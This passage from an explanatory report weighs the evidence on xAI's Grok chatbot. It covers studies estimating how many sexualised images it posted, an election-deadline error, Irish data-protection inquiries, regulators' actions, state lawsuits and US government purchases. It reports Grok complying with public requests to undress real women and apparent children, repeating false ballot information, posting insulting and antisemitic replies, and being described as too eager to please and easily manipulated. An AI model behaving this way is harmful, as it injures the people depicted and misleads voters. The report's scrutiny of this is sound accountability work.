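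Two other estimates came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, and from *Grok Unleashed* (2026), by Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics. The three samples compare as follows.

| Study | Dates of images | Images examined | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
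| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The Times's share implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. This is the best-supported figure, because it uses the largest sample and a deliberately cautious count, and reporters checked a selection of the results by hand. Bouchaud found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. That is about 43 per cent of all images, which is close to the Times's share, although the dates and definitions differ.

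Scaling up the share CCDH found in its sample of 20,000 images gives about three million sexualized images over 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error would change that total by only about 30,000 either way. The total depends far more on CCDH's definition, which included men and children and counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear.

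The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud manually checked the images that seemed to show people aged 18 or under and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. The two samples cover different dates and age was judged differently in each, so the true number could be several thousand or well over 20,000.

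All these figures cover only images posted publicly on X, not those made in Grok's app or on its website. They also do not measure consent, as some users may have altered pictures of themselves. The counts depend on when the images were sampled, because some were later deleted. By 15 January, only 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If CCDH had taken the same sample that day, it would have found about 29 such images instead of 101.

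X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January and tightened the rules again the following week. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that by 13–14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of the images from Grok's account showed people in minimal clothing. The fall suggests that xAI could have prevented many of these images earlier.

### Where the tests and samples agree and conflict

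A controlled test can isolate the effect of a prompt, but the researchers choose the questions and usually leave out the surrounding X thread. Samples of Grok's replies on X include the thread and show what people ask. They can't easily show what caused Grok's behaviour, because xAI may have changed the model, the prompt and the search tool during the period sampled.

Tests and samples of Grok's replies agree most on tone. Fun Mode made Grok less careful with facts, and @GrokSet shows it swearing when users swore or asked it to play a character. Both findings fit xAI's claim that instructions to match the tone of a thread contributed to the July posts. They also suggest that the problem extended beyond those 16 hours. One insulting reply in @GrokSet is dated 17 March 2025 in its own text. The instructions xAI later called old may already have been in use then, or the model may have replied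 this way without them.

The evidence on accuracy seems to conflict. In the conspiracy-theory test, Grok hedged about plain falsehoods, while in the fact-checking study it agreed with professional fact-checkers nearly as closely as they agreed with each other. But the two studies tested different Grok models, and FitzGerald's team chose conspiracy questions likely to draw problematic answers.

Many of Grok's replies to real users don't repeat Musk's opinions, although the Times's results might suggest that it simply echoes him. When a user in @GrokSet accused Musk of helping Turkey's government to silence its opponents, Grok corrected the claim that he was doing so directly. It then said that X's compliance with Turkish orders served President Erdogan's "censorship goals, despite Musk's free speech stance". In another conversation, it cited CCDH's research as evidence that X failed to act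 on hateful posts. These are selected examples, so they show that Grok could contradict its owner but not how often it did.

A stronger study would run real threads from X through Grok under two different prompts. @GrokSet could supply many of the threads, but to protect privacy the released version contains only the posts' identification numbers. Researchers use these to download the text from X, so they cannot retrieve replies that xAI has deleted.

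## What election officials, regulators, courts and government buyers put on record

Researchers cannot recover replies that xAI has deleted, but regulators and courts can order a company to hand over its internal records. Much of what officials have published about Grok is still complaints and announcements of inquiries, which record their objections and questions rather than findings. Claims in a lawsuit are one side's case until a court tests them. A government's decision to buy Grok is weak evidence that it is accurate or safe.

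### The election officials' complaint of August 2024

Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing a Grok reply that falsely listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. All nine deadlines were still ahead, and the candidates for president and vice president on those ballots could still change.

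On 5 August, the chief election officials of five of those states complained to Musk in a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). The signatories were Steve Simon of Minnesota, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan, Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania and Steve Hobbs of Washington. Only paying X subscribers could use Grok at the time, and a disclaimer asked them to verify its answers. But users had copied the false answer into many other posts, which the officials said had reached millions of people. Grok kept repeating the claim until 31 July, ten days after Biden withdrew.

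The five officials asked X to send people with questions about US elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of secretaries of state, as ChatGPT already did. X chose Vote.gov, a government site, instead. By 26 August Grok was recommending it in a line above its election answers, according to Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot*. The officials called both sites trustworthy and thanked X for the change. Fernando pointed out that the change did not address the fake images of candidates that people were making with Grok.

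The letter is a complaint, but it is good evidence that Grok got this wrong, because the officials quoted the reply and run elections in five of the nine states. The error kept coming back over ten days, so it probably had a lasting cause, such as outdated training text or false posts that Grok retrieved from X, rather than being a matter of chance. Nobody outside the company can tell which cause it was. The Vote.gov line doesn't help answer that, because software can add a fixed notice to an answer without making the answer more accurate.

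### Ireland's data protection cases

In Europe, the main questions about Grok's data have gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Under the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases (Data Protection Commission, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026). X's European company is Irish, so the Irish regulator leads for the EU and for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

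In its first case over Grok, Ireland's Data Protection Commission made an urgent application to the High Court in August 2024 about X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year, according to the Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the commitment permanent and the court struck out the case without a ruling, the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced.

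The undertaking was limited to data from those twelve weeks, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). The Law Society Gazette's *AI training comes under DPC scrutiny* (2025) relayed a lawyer's broader description of it as a commitment to stop processing EU data for training Grok. Because the case ended by agreement, the court did not decide whether the training had been lawful.

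The Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry on 11 April 2025 into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok's language models. The issues included lawfulness, meaning whether X had one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the rights of the people concerned. They also included transparency, meaning whether X told users clearly enough what it was doing. The Law Society Gazette added that posts can contain sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, which X may not have filtered out.

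xAI said little about the training data when it released Grok-1's weights in March 2024, but the Irish cases make clear that later models were trained on public posts from X. That gives some support to Musk's remark in July 2025 about "garbage" in the underlying model. But the inquiry concerns whether X was allowed to use the posts, not how they affected Grok's answers, so even a decision against X might not explain any of the controversial replies.

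The second inquiry is closer to Grok's behaviour. On 17 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that it was investigating the apparent creation and publication on X of sexualised images of real people, including children. It cited four articles of the GDPR:

- Article 5 sets basic principles, such as fairness.
- Article 6 requires a legal ground for using the data.
- Article 25 requires a company to design data protection into its product.
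- Article 35 requires it to assess the risks before it starts any high-risk use of personal data.

The last of these could be the most revealing, because it may show whether X wrote a risk assessment before it launched the image tool. If X did, the assessment should show which harms the company expected.

In November 2026 the Commission objected to a newer product called Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user and can come across information about other people as it does so. The Commission asked X to stop training AI models on that information, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Gerke's headline, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, says the regulator stopped the training, but EconoTimes describes a request that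 X complied with rather than an order.

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission published a wider statement on AI agents, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). The Commission said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could read, and had now promised not to. It called such training a breach of the GDPR. The statement does not name the companies, so it is not a finding against X. It also does not mention either of the Grok inquiries.

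### The sexualised images

Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to change it, and the @grok account would post the result publicly. By the end of the month, many users were asking it to undress people, mostly women, who had not agreed to this. Some of the pictures appeared to show children.

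X restricted the tool in stages. In early January it stopped the @grok account from making images for free users, who could still alter photographs with X's own editing button and in Grok's app and website. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The same day, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The @grok account then posted fewer such images, but CBS News found later that month that some users could still make them. By 19 March only paying users could make images in the app and on the website. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women.

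Indonesia blocked Grok from 10 January to 1 February, Malaysia from 11 to 23 January, and the Philippines from 16 to 21 January. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the company added safety measures or promised to. The blocks came quickly and may have put pressure on the company, but they were emergency measures and did not establish how the tool became so permissive.

Other authorities opened investigations or made demands.

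| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X | Inquiry |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Ordered xAI to stop, two days after opening an investigation | Legal demand |
| 23 January | 35 US attorneys general | Wrote jointly to xAI | Complaint |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation into X | Inquiry |
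| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Opened investigations into X and xAI | Inquiry |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices | Criminal investigation |
| 11 June | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Concluded that Grok's image tools had broken Canadian privacy law | Finding |

The Canadian decision is the only finding in the table. The investigations by Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission concern what online platforms must do about illegal content, while the one by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office concerns personal data. French prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms and Grok's Holocaust denial when they added the images to the investigation. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend, and they said his absence would not stop the investigation.

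California's letter was the sharpest early American response. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) told the company to act immediately and said its practices violated state civil law. The joint letter a week later asked xAI how it would fix the tool, remove the existing images and act against the users who made them. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, the joint letter also asked that X users be able to decide whether Grok can edit what they post.

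### The state lawsuits of late 2026

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the company that makes Grok. Both states sued under their consumer protection laws, so the cases are partly about what the company told the public. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General argues that Virginia residents "were misled by the company’s false reassurances".

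Virginia's larger claim is that the weak safeguards were deliberate. Its lawyers called them "not a failure but a feature", according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. They say the company removed industry-standard protections and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users. They also say that limiting the tool to paying users did not stop the abuse and only made it profitable. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and any resulting profits.

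The most useful evidence in the case may be xAI's instructions to Grok. Virginia says the published system prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Outsiders can check this claim against the public files. If those lines were in use, xAI chose them, unlike the stray code it blamed for the posts of July 2025. It is less certain that they caused the images, because xAI may have controlled its image tool mainly through other instructions or filters that it did not publish.

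Much of the rest is not new evidence. Rankin notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on news outlets' investigative reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmation of that reporting.

xAI's reply was that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and has no place on X or in Grok, and that the same goes for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It blamed "bad actors" for finding ways to misuse the tool and said that it had tightened protections promptly. It had already taken one such user to court. In July 2026 it sued a man who, it alleged, had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material, as reported by Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

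The states' main point is that Grok should have refused users' requests for the images. That point still applies even though some users deliberately got around the limits, because in the first days many people simply asked in public and Grok complied.

New Mexico sued on 1 December, and its complaint goes further by naming Musk personally, along with his companies, as MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reported. It also alleges, according to Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026), that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce such material, sometimes without anyone asking for it, and that managers ignored or dismissed the warnings. The state says dozens of the images show New Mexicans, including children. It wants a court order against the companies, $5,000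 for each wilful violation and the profits.

If the case goes ahead, the alleged warnings could become some of the best evidence about Grok, because New Mexico would have to support them with documents or witnesses. It would also be hard to blame bad actors for output that nobody requested. As of 5 December, these were still allegations in an 83-page complaint filed four days earlier.

### Grok in the US government

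Some government officials were buying Grok while regulators were investigating it. On 14 July 2025, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the US defence department announced a contract under which it could pay xAI up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got contracts with the same limit, to develop national security uses of their AI. xAI named its offer "Grok for Government" and said it would include models customised for national security work.

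The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, dropped a planned deal for Grok after the July posts. But in September 2025 it agreed that any agency could use Grok 4 for 18 months for 42 cents, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their chatbots to agencies for a dollar. At these prices, an agency could sign up without first deciding that Grok was any good.

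In January 2026, during the outcry over the images, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would soon run on the military's unclassified and classified networks. The military reportedly used it during the war with Iran later that year. By August, Grok was also available on GenAI.mil, the Defence Department's website where staff can use commercial AI models.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the contract in September 2025. She raised Grok's antisemitic posts and its errors, and asked whether Musk had gained an unfair advantage from his time in government. She wrote again in March 2026 about Grok's access to classified networks. A coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. It based one argument on the Trump administration's own policy, which requires AI the government buys to be truthful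 and politically neutral.

Officials did not dispute that the posts were bad. The defence department's AI office told NBC News that several companies' models had produced questionable output, and that the risks were no reason to exclude any of them from what was still a trial. Hegseth argued instead that the military needed AI without ideological limits on lawful uses. xAI's best answer to the critics is its explanation of the July posts. It blamed software around the public bot and said no other service using its models had been affected.

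If xAI is right about that, the July posts are poor evidence about the government version. A military analyst doesn't question the model in a thread of posts by hostile strangers, and the software around the model can differ. The images also came from a tool that an agency might not use or could switch off. More direct evidence came in February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that GSA officials had warned colleagues that Grok was too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. A newspaper's account of a warning is still weaker evidence than published test results would be.

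Problems in the model itself are more likely to carry over to a government version. The GSA agreement includes Grok 4, the model that looked up Musk's opinions. xAI's first fix was a change to the system prompt, so a government version with a different prompt would need the same change or a corrected model.
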